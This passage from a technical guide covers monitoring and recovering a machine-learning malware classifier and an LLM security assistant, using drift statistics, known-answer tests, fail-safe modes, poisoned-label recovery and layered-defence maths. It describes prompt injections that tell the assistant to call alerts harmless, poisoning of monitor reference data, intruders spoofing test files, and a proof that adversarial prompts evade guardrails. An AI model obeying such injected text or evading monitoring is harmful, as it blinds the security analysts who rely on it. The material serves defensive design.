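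The example organisation can use a similarity check as a simple alarm for careless attackers, but it shouldn't rely on the check to stop skilled ones. The earlier decision to withhold scores from outsiders offers more protection, because an attacker then learns at most whether a file got through.

### Measuring drift

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far a distribution has moved from a reference period. Lenders have long used it to check credit scores. The team divides the classifier's scores into ranges and calculates

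PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of scores in range i during the reference period and aᵢ is the share now.

| Score | Reference share | Share today | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 90% | 84% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 6% | 8% | 0.006 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 3% | 5% | 0.010 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1% | 3% | 0.022 |
| **Total** | 100% | 100% | **0.042** |

By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. A malware classifier's PSI could stay below 0.1 even if the number of items in its highest score range rose from 10,000 to 30,000 a day. The usual limits are therefore too loose for such a classifier, because its most important scores are in a small range.

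The right limit also depends on the sample size. With four ranges and a very large reference set, random variation alone gives an average PSI of about 3/N for a sample of N files, which is 0.03 for 100 files and 0.000003 for a million. The team could calculate the PSI for each pair of ordinary days in the past three months and raise an alarm when a new value is higher than nearly all of these.

The PSI can't reveal a small attack. If 100 malicious files that would normally score above 0.75 now score below 0.25, the index rises by about 0.000001, which is less than the random variation. The formula also fails when a range is empty, because the logarithm then has no finite value, so teams usually merge such a range with its neighbour.

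The same calculation can detect changes in inputs, such as file size or the share of files with a valid signature. These changes don't show whether the model's answers have become worse. The team needs correct labels to measure that, and these arrive late.

Checking a random sample of the files that the classifier passed reveals little when few of them are malicious. If 100 of a million such files are malicious, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Checking files that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, as is rescanning older files after a month, when antivirus products may recognise them. But neither method gives an unbiased estimate of how much malware the classifier misses.

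### Attack, new product or changed season

Drift is a reason to investigate, and an attack is only one of its possible causes. The NCSC notes that a spike in a model's errors can follow an attack, unfamiliar inputs or ordinary drift. Suppose the share of high scores triples, as in the table. The team can narrow down the cause in this order:

1. **Check the service.** The team verifies the release's signature and scores some old files again. If the same files now get different scores, the model, the threshold or the feature extractor has changed. The cause is then a fault or tampering, whatever has happened to the inputs.
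2. **Find out where the change is.** If the old scores are unchanged, the inputs must be different. The team calculates the PSI separately for each department, sensor and type of file.
3. **Look for an ordinary explanation.** A new product usually appears on the day of its installation, on many computers, with the same signer and the same few hashes. A seasonal change should resemble the same weeks of last year, for instance when the accounts department opens thousands of spreadsheets at the end of the tax year.
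4. **Label a random sample.** Analysts examine perhaps 50 files from the range that grew. An attack becomes more likely if the files come from a few senders, have different hashes but share odd features, and don't belong to any known product.

The fourth step is necessary even when the third finds an explanation, because an attacker may wait for a large software installation and hide in it. The team should leave the suspicious files out of the next week's training until it has an answer.

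Detecting slow changes requires a second reference period. If the share of high scores grows by a tenth each week, it triples in 12 weeks. The PSI between consecutive weeks stays below 0.0003, but between the first week and the last it reaches about 0.025. Comparing each week with both the previous one and a fixed period reveals both sudden and slow changes.

The reference data must also be free of attack queries. Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the supposedly harmless set that their detector used for comparison. When attack queries made up 1% of that set, the detection rate for groups containing 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31%. When they made up 5% of the set, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless groups and almost none of the groups containing 5% attack queries, because it had learned that mixture as normal. A team that automatically replaces its reference data every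 week may therefore train the monitor to accept an attack.

### Test inputs with known answers

Known-answer tests avoid much of this uncertainty because the team controls the input. The team sends a file whose correct result it already knows and compares the output with that result.

The example organisation might keep 300 test files: 150 harmless files and 150 malware samples, five from each of 30 important families. Every 15 minutes, a test computer sends ten of them through the normal path without running them. This adds 960 tests a day, less than 0.1% of the traffic, and covers the whole set every seven and a half hours.

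The team makes two comparisons. It first checks each score against the one it recorded when it approved the release. The same model should give the same score for the same file, apart from tiny rounding differences. If someone replaces the classifier, most scores will change at least slightly, so the first ten tests after the change will probably reveal it. Checking only the verdicts might miss a replacement that still flags most malware.

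The second comparison checks the model's output on the test files against their true labels. If poisoned data corrupted the classifier before approval, the recorded scores came from the corrupted model, so the current scores will match them perfectly. Only the true labels can show that the model now passes a malware family it should catch. They will not reveal a backdoor unless a test file contains the attacker's chosen pattern.

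An intruder who controls the parser could try to recognise the test files and process them correctly while falsifying the results for other files. The team makes this harder by changing the test computer and adding new test files every week. It stores the list of test files with the alert service, where the parser can't read it. The alert service uses the list to keep test results out of the training data and the drift statistics.

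Each test should follow the whole path to an alert on an analyst's screen, because a classifier that scores a file correctly is of little use if the alert service has stopped working. The team can send a few tests from each group of sensors to detect a broken connection in one office as well.

The assistant needs a different kind of test because its wording varies. The team can give it old alerts with known causes, some of which contain a sentence telling it to call the alert harmless. The team then checks whether the summary states the correct cause and whether the assistant requested the right action. If the assistant obeys such sentences one time in ten, 20 independent tests containing them have an 88% chance of catching it at least once, compared with 27% for three tests.

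### What NIST's proof establishes

The proof that NIST announced in June 2026 comes from Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Apostol Vassilev, who is also the first author of NIST's attack taxonomy, considers systems that block some prompts and allow others. He calls any mechanism that enforces the rules a "checker". The proof applies a known argument about the limits of mathematical proof to such a checker:

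1. Take a forbidden prompt x and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. Only a finite number of programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
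4. This search program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store n. For a large n, it is shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x. That contradicts the statement.

The checker can never verify some true statements about forbidden prompts, so Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompt will get past any fixed set of rules. He extends the argument to real models, which limit prompt length, and adds that nobody has the resources to test every prompt within that limit.

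The conclusion goes further than the formal argument supports. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, which a filter doesn't need to know to block a prompt. A filter that refused every prompt would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The theorem doesn't address how many ordinary requests a system must accept, so it can't by itself show that every useful filter has a gap. Vassilev's other argument is more persuasive in practice. Attackers can phrase the same request in effectively unlimited ways, and researchers keep finding wordings that work.

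The proof also doesn't show that monitoring will catch what the filters miss, because Vassilev counts monitoring, including drift and anomaly detection, among the guardrails his result covers. He doesn't estimate how many successful prompts exist or how hard they are to find, and his proof gives attackers no method for finding them. The proof concerns prompts to systems built on language models, so in the example it applies to the assistant but not the malware classifier.

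Continuously updating guardrails helps because a new rule may block a prompt that worked yesterday, which forces attackers to find another. In NIST's announcement, Vassilev recommends having people constantly test for new attacks, updating the guardrails regularly, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. The stated goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

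The example organisation would therefore add every newly discovered injection to the assistant's known-answer tests and repeat the tests after each model update. It also has another reason to keep the hourly limit on disconnections outside the model, since the response service can enforce that limit without recognising malicious text.

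## Containing an attack and restoring a trusted model

Suppose an alarm goes off because the classifier's scores for ten old test files have changed. An attacker may have replaced the model, or an engineer may have made a mistake. Meanwhile, about 12 items arrive every second, and the organisation has to decide what to do with them before it knows the cause.

### Fail open, fail closed or fall back

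When a system can't check its inputs, it can let everything pass (fail open), block everything (fail closed), or fall back to a simpler method, such as an older model or a few fixed rules.

If operators don't choose in advance how a system should behave when its model fails, that behavior depends on the software's error handling. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions put duplicate rows into the file that lists the model's features. The model used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked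 many human visitors.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes the rule the company has followed since then. If the software can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last good one ("fail stale"). If that one is missing, the software fails open or closed, depending on what Cloudflare has chosen for each service. The bot classifier fails open because Cloudflare prefers a few unwanted bots to an outage.

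It is less obvious whether a malware classifier should fail open, letting new files through unchecked, or fail closed, holding them all. Suppose, with invented figures, that holding every new file makes 2,000 employees lose ten minutes each per hour, or 333 hours of work in total. Suppose also that four malicious files arrive in an ordinary hour, each has a 1% chance of getting past the other defences, and each infection leads to the loss of 5,000 hours of work. The average loss from failing open is then 4 × 0.01 × 5,000 = 200 hours for each hour the classifier is down. But someone who disabled the classifier on purpose would send malware during the outage, perhaps ten times the usual amount, which would raise that average to 2,000 hours.

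Simple rules do better than either. The organisation could allow files signed by publishers it already trusts, allow files its sensors first recorded more than a month ago, and hold the rest. The last row assumes that these rules hold 5% of files and stop 90% of the malware.

| Choice | Hours lost in an ordinary hour | Hours lost in an hour under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 200 | 2,000 |
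| Fail closed | 333 | 333 |
| Simple rules | 37 | 217 |

The example organisation would therefore use the rules for the few minutes it takes to load an older release. If the rules fail as well, it should fail closed whenever it suspects an attack.

As soon as anyone doubts the assistant, it should lose its permission to request disconnections. The Coder Cafe's *Fail Open, Fail Closed* describes a similar choice at Google, where a service that must approve disruptive actions, such as rebooting a machine, rejects a request if it lacks the information to decide. Blocking the assistant's requests may leave an infected computer connected for longer, so the response service should keep acting on fixed rules for clear-cut cases.

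The assistant's summaries should stop too, since a false one could lead an analyst to close a real alert. A plain list of the related log entries can replace them. If the analysts handle 200 alerts a day and each alert takes ten minutes longer, that adds about 33 hours of daily work. The organisation could manage this for a day or two by postponing the least urgent alerts.

### The order of work after suspected tampering

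NIST's outline lists fail-safe procedures and automated responses to integrity violations without describing them. The order below is worked out for the example's classifier.

1. Preserve the evidence. The team copies the machine's memory and disk before anyone restarts it, because a restart erases the weights that the service was actually using. The copy may contain keys, so the team encrypts it.
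2. Cut the outbound connections, using network equipment outside the affected machine. This doesn't disturb the memory, so a second person can do it during the copying. If data is visibly leaving, it comes first. NSA also recommends having a way to disconnect all inbound connections to a model in a major incident.
3. Revoke the credentials and keys that the service or its administrators could have exposed, all together and from a clean computer. Spreading this over several days, as Trivy's team did, gives an attacker time to steal the replacements.
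4. Load the last verified release on a newly built machine. NSA recommends archiving an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof place. The team checks the signature and runs the known-answer tests before sending real files to the model.
5. Re-score everything that passed in the meantime. If the tampering lasted three days, that is three million items, which take a little over eight hours at 100 a second. Programs that employees have already run come first.
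6. Find where the change entered. The team compares the model's hash at each stage, from the training system to the release store, the server's disk and the copied memory. The change entered just before the first stage where the hash differs.

O'Reilly's *Design for Recovery* warns that rolling back a release, as in step 4, may reintroduce security vulnerabilities. The organisation should therefore store the model separately from the software that runs it, so that it can load earlier weights into a container with current security patches.

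Step 5 relies on the numbers that the feature extractor stored for each file. If the intruder controlled the file parser, those numbers may be false, and the team has to process the original files again.

If all the hashes in step 6 match, nobody altered the model after training. The fault must then be in the threshold or other settings, the training code, or the data. The team should stop the weekly retraining until it finds the cause, or the next release may have the same fault.

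### Recovering from poisoned labels

Backups copy corrupted data along with everything else. If an attacker has been changing labels for three months, the newest backup is the worst one to restore because it contains all three months of false labels. Every model trained on those labels still has a valid signature.

Suppose the team discovers in week 49 that the classifier misses most samples of one ransomware family. The team has archived every weekly release, so it can run them all on the same samples. Releases up to number 40 catch about 95% of the samples, and later ones about 40%. The team should look for a sudden drop like this, because a low rate in a very old release may only mean that the family didn't exist yet.

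The damage became visible in release 41, but the poisoning may have started earlier, with too few false labels to have an effect. The team therefore examines the false labels and finds that most came from one analyst's account. The first dates from week 38, according to the label records, which give the time, account and session for every change. The last clean training set is therefore from week 37.

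If the organisation kept backups for only 30 days, it would no longer have that set. It should keep the labels used for every release for at least a year.

The team trains a new model from scratch on the week 37 data, because continuing from the current weights could preserve the effects of the false labels. The team then decides which later labels to add, since without them the classifier would be 12 weeks out of date. If analysts add 1,000 labels a week, there are 12,000 later labels, of which perhaps 600 came from the stolen account. The team discards those 600 and checks a random 400 of the other 11,400. If it finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.75% of the 11,400 are wrong.

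That could still leave around 85 false labels, which may be enough to hide one family. The analysts should therefore recheck every label for the affected family and for files that resemble it. They should also replace any label that an earlier model supplied, since the poisoned model may have passed on its errors.

When poisoned samples come from outside, the team can't trace them through a stolen account. It can group the affected family's training files by source and date, but may never find the first poisoned sample. In that case, it should choose a training set from well before the drop and accept more relabelling.

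### Limits on automatic isolation

The response service can disconnect computers from the network when the classifier raises its strongest alarms, without waiting for the assistant or an analyst. An attacker with no skill in machine learning can exploit this by emailing well-known malware to all 2,000 employees. If the service disconnects every computer where the classifier finds malware, the organisation's own defence takes all its employees offline. The service should quarantine a file that hasn't run, and disconnect the computer only if the file has started running.

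Ordinary false alarms could do the same damage. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a million items a day produce about 1,000 false alarms. Isolation therefore needs a much stricter threshold than an alert. At a rate of 0.001%, there would be about ten false isolations a day.

Even then, a bad release or a software update could trigger hundreds of alarms at once, so the organisation needs an hourly cap on automatic isolations. It might double the largest number of computers that really needed isolation in any hour of the past year. If that number was ten, the cap is 20 an hour, or 1% of its computers, and any further isolation needs an analyst's approval. The assistant's limit of five an hour counts towards the cap, and the other 15 are reserved for the classifier and fixed rules so that someone who misleads the assistant can't use up the whole allowance.

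The cap should apply to any 60-minute period. If the count restarted on the hour, the service could isolate 20 computers at 10:59 and 20 more at 11:00.

In a real outbreak on 200 computers, the service would isolate the first 20 immediately and need nine more hours for the rest. It should therefore alert an analyst when it reaches the cap, and the analyst can approve isolating the remaining computers in groups. At five minutes for each group of 60, the other 180 would take 15 minutes. If nobody answers at night, most of the infected computers stay connected, so an organisation with this cap needs someone on call.

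### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

Even without an attacker, a security product can disable computers on a far larger scale. The American company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a sensor that protects its customers' computers. On Windows, Falcon includes a kernel driver that loads early so it can stop malware that starts before ordinary programs. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

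The update that caused the outage was a file of patterns for recognising suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike sends out between software releases to keep up with new attacks. It didn't change Falcon's machine-learning models. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch the company introduced in February. The definition of a new type of pattern, for monitoring how programs on the same computer exchange data, had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

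The tests did not catch the missing value because they used a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read that value. All 12 fixed cases in the automated tests used the wildcard, as did the first four patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checks new patterns approved it because it had also been written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. On customers' computers, the sensor read past the end of its list and tried to use what was there as a memory address. The address was invalid, so Windows crashed.

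CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the patterns because it trusted the March test, the checking program and the earlier successful releases. It withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but those that had crashed needed repair. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*, the fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the file. At 15 minutes a machine, ten technicians would need 50 hours to repair the example's 2,000 computers.

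Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024) reports experts' estimates that this was the largest IT outage in history. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

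Backup servers didn't help if they ran the same sensor and received the same file. CrowdStrike had a way to limit this kind of failure but used it only for the sensor software. It installed new versions on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and let other customers stay one or two versions behind. It sent the pattern files to everyone at once. An attacker who took over such an update channel could reach just as many computers.

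### Validation, staged release and rollback

CrowdStrike first improved its validation. Its build tools now compare the number of fields with the number of values, the sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it, and the tests use a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike also tests each new pattern, instead of relying on a test of the first pattern of each type. Model releases need the same kind of checks. The example organisation should load each candidate with the program that will run it in service, because a separate checking program may contain its designers' wrong assumptions.

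CrowdStrike also introduced staged release, in which a new pattern goes first to a small test group and then to increasingly larger groups, called rings. After each ring, the company waits and checks for crashes or a jump in false alarms. Customers can now choose when and where they receive the patterns. Since then, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) has required security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, monitor them and test their own incident response. Microsoft lets customers set up rings for its own Defender product and suggests starting with less valuable machines.

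The example's classifier runs on one central server, so the rings determine whose files get the new release's verdicts. For the first day, the server scores every file with both releases but acts only on the old one's verdicts. It then acts on the new verdicts for 20 computers, then 200, then all 2,000. Twenty computers produce about 10,000 items a day, enough to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, which would mean 50 false alarms a day instead of 10.

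A fault that affects one computer in 1,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing among the first 20 and an 18% chance among the first 200. Staging is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor.

Staging an update delays protection, which is why CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent urgent updates to everyone at once, but the delay can be short. The faulty CrowdStrike pattern crashed a computer the next time the sensor checked data exchanged between programs, so waiting even ten minutes after updating the first ring would probably have exposed it. For the example's weekly release, a delay of two or three days would do little harm.

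Rollback is fastest if the server keeps the previous release in memory. Sensors on employees' computers need to be able to roll back on their own, because a computer that crashes at start-up can't download a repair. Each sensor should keep the last working file and return to it after two failed starts. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, on 17 November 2026 Windows 11 gained a platform that lets security products watch for and block harmful activity without running their own code in the kernel. The platform can also restore the system if a product causes problems at start-up. CrowdStrike's Falcon is due to support it in early 2027, but CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to its kernel protection, so Falcon's kernel driver will probably remain.

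### Rehearsing recovery

Cloudflare's timeline for November 2025 shows where the time goes in a recovery.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the first customer errors to the first automatic detection | 3 minutes |
| From detection to confidence about the cause | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| From there to a good file on the whole network | 53 minutes |
| From there until every service was normal | 2 hours 36 minutes |

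Diagnosis was slow partly because the system kept recovering. It generated a new feature file every five minutes, and at first some were good and some bad. Cloudflare's separately hosted status page also happened to go down at the same time, and Cloudflare's team suspected an attack. The team in our example shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before going back to the last verified release. Once it has saved the evidence, it can switch and keep investigating the saved copy.

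Security controls can also delay a repair. Cloudflare (2026) reports that its controls kept staff from tools they needed, and some customers couldn't log in because the login page relied on a service that was down. The company has since built backup ways into 18 key services. After smaller exercises, it held a drill for more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. The example organisation needs an emergency route that works when the identity server is down, with two people holding the hardware keys and an alarm whenever someone uses them. It should also add the recovery team's computers to the list of machines that the response service never disconnects.

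Twice a year, the auditor could run a drill by approving a secret replacement of the model on a copy of the system and measuring the following times. The targets are suggestions for this example.

| What to time | Target |
|---|---|
| From the change to an alarm that a person reads | 30 minutes |
| From the alarm to the simple rules taking over | 5 minutes |
| From the alarm to the last exposed credential no longer working | 1 hour |
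| From the alarm to a verified release scoring files on a new machine | 1 hour |
| Re-scoring three days of items | 12 hours |
| Finding the last clean training set and retraining from it | 2 days |
| Reconnecting 20 isolated computers | 15 minutes |

The team should try the old credentials after revoking them, since a token may still work after the ticket is closed. It should also run at least one drill at night, without the engineer who built the release system, so that the others have to work from the written instructions.

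## Testing whether the layers work together

A recovery drill measures how quickly the organisation restores a trusted model after a successful attack. The organisation also needs to know the joint miss rate, which is the share of attacks that get past every layer. This rate depends on how many attacks each layer misses and on whether the layers miss the same ones.

### Combining miss rates

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the second layer misses 10% of whatever gets past the first, so the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the joint miss rate stays at 10%.

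Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, whose 2019 paper *Defense in Depth* shares its title with two older sources, describes the overlap with a dependence factor f. For n layers that each miss a share p of attacks,

joint miss rate = fⁿ⁻¹pⁿ

The factor is 1 if the layers fail independently, above 1 if they tend to fail together, and below 1 if one tends to catch what another misses.

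Reliability engineers use a different number, the beta factor, which Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, calls the standard treatment of common-cause failure. Here β is the share of a layer's misses whose cause defeats the other layers too. In the simplest version, the remaining misses are independent:

joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The table applies both formulas to layers that each miss 10%. In the middle row, a fifth of each layer's misses have a shared cause.

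| Dependence | Two layers | Three layers, using f | Three layers, using β |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (f = 1, β = 0) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Partial (f = 2.64, β = 0.2) | 2.64% | 0.7% | 2.05% |
| Full (f = 10, β = 1) | 10% | 10% | 10% |

When the layers are partially dependent, the two formulas give the same joint miss rate for two layers but different rates for three. In Lohn's formula, a third layer still catches most of what the first two miss. In the beta formula, a shared cause defeats every layer, however many there are, so the joint miss rate can never fall below βp, which is 2% here. The beta formula better describes a stolen administrator credential.

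The difference affects Lohn's conclusion that the number of layers a defender needs grows much more slowly than the number of attackers. If the layers are independent and each misses 10% of attacks, two layers keep the chance that any of ten attackers gets through just below 10%. Keeping it below 10% takes three layers against a hundred attackers and four against a thousand. But if β is 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten attackers gets through is at least 18%, however many layers the defender adds.

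Some layers are useful mainly because they slow an intruder down. Lohn models this as a race in which the intruder breaks layers while the defender finds and repairs them. The defender needs more layers than

(time to notice and repair a broken layer) / (time to find and break one)

If an intruder needs two hours to break each layer and the security team needs five hours to stop the intrusion, three layers are enough. If the team takes 12 hours at night, the system needs seven layers. This calculation depends on the intruder breaking layers one at a time and on each broken layer giving the team another chance to notice the intruder.

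Combining detectors involves a tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose two independent detectors each miss 10% of attacks and mistakenly flag 0.1% of the example's million daily items. If the team responds when either detector flags an item, it misses 1% of attacks but gets about 2,000 false alarms a day. If it responds only when both flag an item, it gets about one false alarm a day but misses 19% of attacks.

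### What tests of paired products found

*Correlation Of Detection Failures* (Frei, 2013) compared test results for 37 security products from 24 vendors. The results came from NSS Labs, a company that tested security products for buyers. The products were firewalls and intrusion-prevention systems, which inspect network traffic, and endpoint products, such as antivirus software, which run on users' computers.

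NSS engineers attacked the products with exploits, pieces of code or data that take advantage of a software flaw. The study's headline figure of 1,711 exploits applies only to the 2013 firewall test. The engineers used 1,486 in the two network tests of 2012 and 43 in the endpoint test.

No product caught every exploit. Frei then counted the exploits that both products missed in each of 606 pairs, and found that only 19 pairs (3%) together caught every exploit. The "predicted" column below assumes that the products in a pair miss exploits independently.

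| Pair | Average miss rate of each product | Predicted for the pair | Measured for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoint products | 45.4% | 20.51% | 26.00% |
| Two intrusion-prevention systems | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% |
| Two firewalls from 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% |
| Two firewalls from 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% |
| An intrusion-prevention system and a 2012 firewall | 5.6% and 8.9% | 0.50% | 1.07% |
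| An intrusion-prevention system and a 2013 firewall | 5.5% and 3.0% | 0.16% | 0.46% |
| A 2012 firewall and a 2013 firewall | 8.8% and 3.0% | 0.26% | 0.64% |

Overall, single network devices missed 5.8% of exploits and pairs missed 0.8%. If the devices failed independently, pairs would miss 0.34%, the square of the single-device rate. Single endpoint products missed 45.4% and pairs missed 26.0%, compared with 20.6% if failures were independent. Adding a second product therefore helped in both groups, but less than if failures had been independent.

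Squaring the average miss rate gives only a rough prediction. If one device misses 1% and another 9%, the average is 5% and its square is 0.25%, but the correct prediction for the pair is 1% × 9%, or 0.09%. Averaging Frei's predictions over all 528 network pairs gives 0.32%, so squaring works well here.

The ratio of measured to predicted misses can also mislead, because a high miss rate limits how large the ratio can get. Endpoint pairs missed 1.3 times as many exploits as predicted, and network pairs about 2.4 times. But even two identical copies of an endpoint product that misses 45.4% of exploits would miss only 2.2 times as many as predicted. By the beta formula, β is about 0.4 for the endpoint products and 0.1 for the network devices, which suggests that the endpoint products were less independent despite their lower ratio.

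Averages also understate the error for the worst pairs. The independence assumption underestimated the rate for 554 of the 606 pairs (91%). For 58 pairs, the measured rate was more than ten times the predicted rate, and for one it was 87 times.

Eight exploits got past all nine firewalls in the 2013 test. If the firewalls had missed exploits independently, the expected number would have been less than a billionth of one exploit. On average, a pair of these firewalls both missed about 15 exploits. More than half of those were the eight that every firewall missed, so adding any or all of the other seven firewalls would not have stopped those eight.

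Frei attributes the shared misses to most vendors using the same sources of information about threats and flaws. That is plausible, but the tests used only known exploits and measured which ones the products missed, not why. Too few exploits appeared in both the endpoint and network tests for NSS to compare pairs of products across them, so the study gives no figure for combining antivirus software with a firewall, which is the sort of combination most people mean by layered defence. The individual rates are 13 years old and are a poor guide to current products. The pattern of shared misses is more likely to have lasted, because it depends on products having similar designs and sources. In October 2026, Yang reported a similar pattern in a newer setting, where pairs of AI judges missed many of the same harmful actions. The misses of a rule-based filter and an AI judge were almost independent,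 though the data couldn't establish independence.

### Choosing layers that miss different attacks

The mathematics of shared misses is older than these tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, adapted it from research on software reliability. Suppose detector A misses attack x with probability θ_A(x), and detector B misses it with probability θ_B(x). If Q_A and Q_B are their average miss rates over all the attacks the organisation faces, then

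joint miss rate = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. The formula assumes that the detectors fail independently on any given attack, but over the whole mix of attacks their failures are independent only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose half the malware the example organisation receives is padded with harmless text, as in the Cylance case, and the other half waits a day before doing damage. The classifier misses 18% of the padded files and 2% of the delayed ones, or 10% overall. The organisation is choosing a second detector.

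| Second detector | Misses padded files | Misses delayed files | Average | Both detectors miss | Both miss the type that suits the attacker best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another classifier that reads the same text | 18% | 2% | 10% | 1.64% | 3.24% |
| A detector equally good at both types | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.00% | 1.80% |
| A monitor of running programs | 2% | 22% | 12% | 0.40% | 0.44% |

Of the three detectors, the program monitor is the weakest alone but the best one to combine with the classifier. A buyer who ranked the detectors by individual scores would choose one of the others.

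The last column matters because attackers choose what to send. Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities still apply to deliberate attacks because the defender doesn't know which attack will come next. That is fair, but the mix of attacks can change as soon as attackers learn what works. If every attacker pads their files, the joint miss rate with the second classifier almost doubles, from 1.64% to 3.24%. With the program monitor, it falls slightly, to 0.36%.

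A team can't measure θ for every possible attack, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring miss rates by type of attack. These rates also limit how much a pair can miss, even if its members' failures within a type aren't independent, because the pair can't miss more of any type than its better member does. The classifier and the program monitor therefore miss at most 2% of each type. For the classifier and its near-copy, the same calculation gives a limit of 10% overall, so adding the near-copy guarantees no improvement.

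Designers can make layers differ in three ways. They can separate the work, for example by giving it to teams that don't talk to each other. They can force differences, for example by requiring a different algorithm. Or they can tailor each layer to the attacks that the others are most likely to miss, as in the choice of the program monitor. Separation can at best make layers fail independently, and in experiments, separately written versions of the same program have usually fallen short of that. Tailoring can do better than independence, but the team must know where its existing layers are weak.

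Software diversity can also do harm. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on networks whose computers ran different versions of the same kinds of software. The effect on security depended heavily on how many vulnerabilities each version had. When diversity helped, using different software at several levels (applications, libraries and operating systems) worked better than using it at only one. Assuming that the versions had independent vulnerabilities made the network look harder to attack than it was.

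Adding a second version of the example's file parser could make attacks easier. If the organisation sends half its files to one parser and half to the other, an attacker needs a bug in only one of them. If both parsers must process every file and produce the same 2,568 numbers, an intruder who controls one can no longer falsify the results unnoticed. But every file then reaches the buggier parser, and attackers have more code to exploit.

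### Layers that weaken one another

One layer can also change how well another works. In the example, a network monitor can read the size, time and destination of a sensor's encrypted message but not its contents, so it can't recognise an invented log event. The team could let the monitor decrypt the traffic, but it would then hold keys for all 2,000 sensors and become a more attractive target than any single sensor. The intake service has to decrypt the messages anyway, so it's better for that service to record what it receives.

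This problem is harder with the assistant's protected virtual machine, which hides its memory from the rented server's operator and therefore from any monitoring program on the host. The team has to collect records inside the virtual machine, where an intruder could falsify them. Network rules outside the virtual machine provide a second, cruder record, because an intruder can't hide a blocked connection from equipment they don't control.

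Monitoring can weaken isolation. A program that records the system calls of every container needs high privileges on the host. If the code that reads container activity has a bug, an intruder in one container may exploit it to take over the machine, even if the kernel and gVisor have no flaws. Installing the same monitoring program on every machine also gives them all a shared weakness, as happened accidentally in CrowdStrike's outage. The team can reduce these risks by granting the program only the privileges it uses, collecting records on the host without interpreting them there, and updating one machine at a time.

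Logs tend to collect secrets, as LiteLLM's did. The assistant's log is especially at risk because it contains every text the assistant reads. If an engineer pastes a password into a support ticket, the password may appear in the ticket system, the assistant's log and the log server's backup, each with different access rules. The team can check for this by putting a fake password in a ticket and searching every log store for it a day later.

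Isolation also conflicts with recovery. Regularly replacing the file parser removes intruders but erases the memory that investigators would want to examine. The host can resolve this by pausing and saving a parser that has triggered an alarm instead of deleting it.

Defences built into a model can conflict too. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) present a framework for testing such defences in combination. They examined 35 published defences but integrated only 11, partly because many of the others had no public code or no longer ran. They then generated more than 700 combinations and measured their effects on a small image classifier.

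Training on evasive examples (adversarial training) conflicted with a method for removing backdoors after training, meaning that at least one defence's score fell by more than 2%. Filtering suspicious examples out of the data before adversarial training raised both defences' scores by more than 5%. Adversarial training also conflicted with watermarking, which hides a pattern in a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy.

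The order of the steps sometimes mattered. Filtering the data and adding a watermark worked equally well in either order, but with adversarial training included, filtering first gave a better watermark. Defences applied before or during training changed the results of others in more than 95% of combinations, though sometimes for the better.

These results come from one dataset and one type of neural network, and Sharma and colleagues contradicted earlier work on several pairs, perhaps because they used different versions of the defences. The same pairs may not conflict in a malware classifier, especially one built from decision trees. If the example organisation adds adversarial training to a classifier whose training data it already filters, it should retest both defences and check each malware family again before approving the release.

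### One cause that defeats several layers

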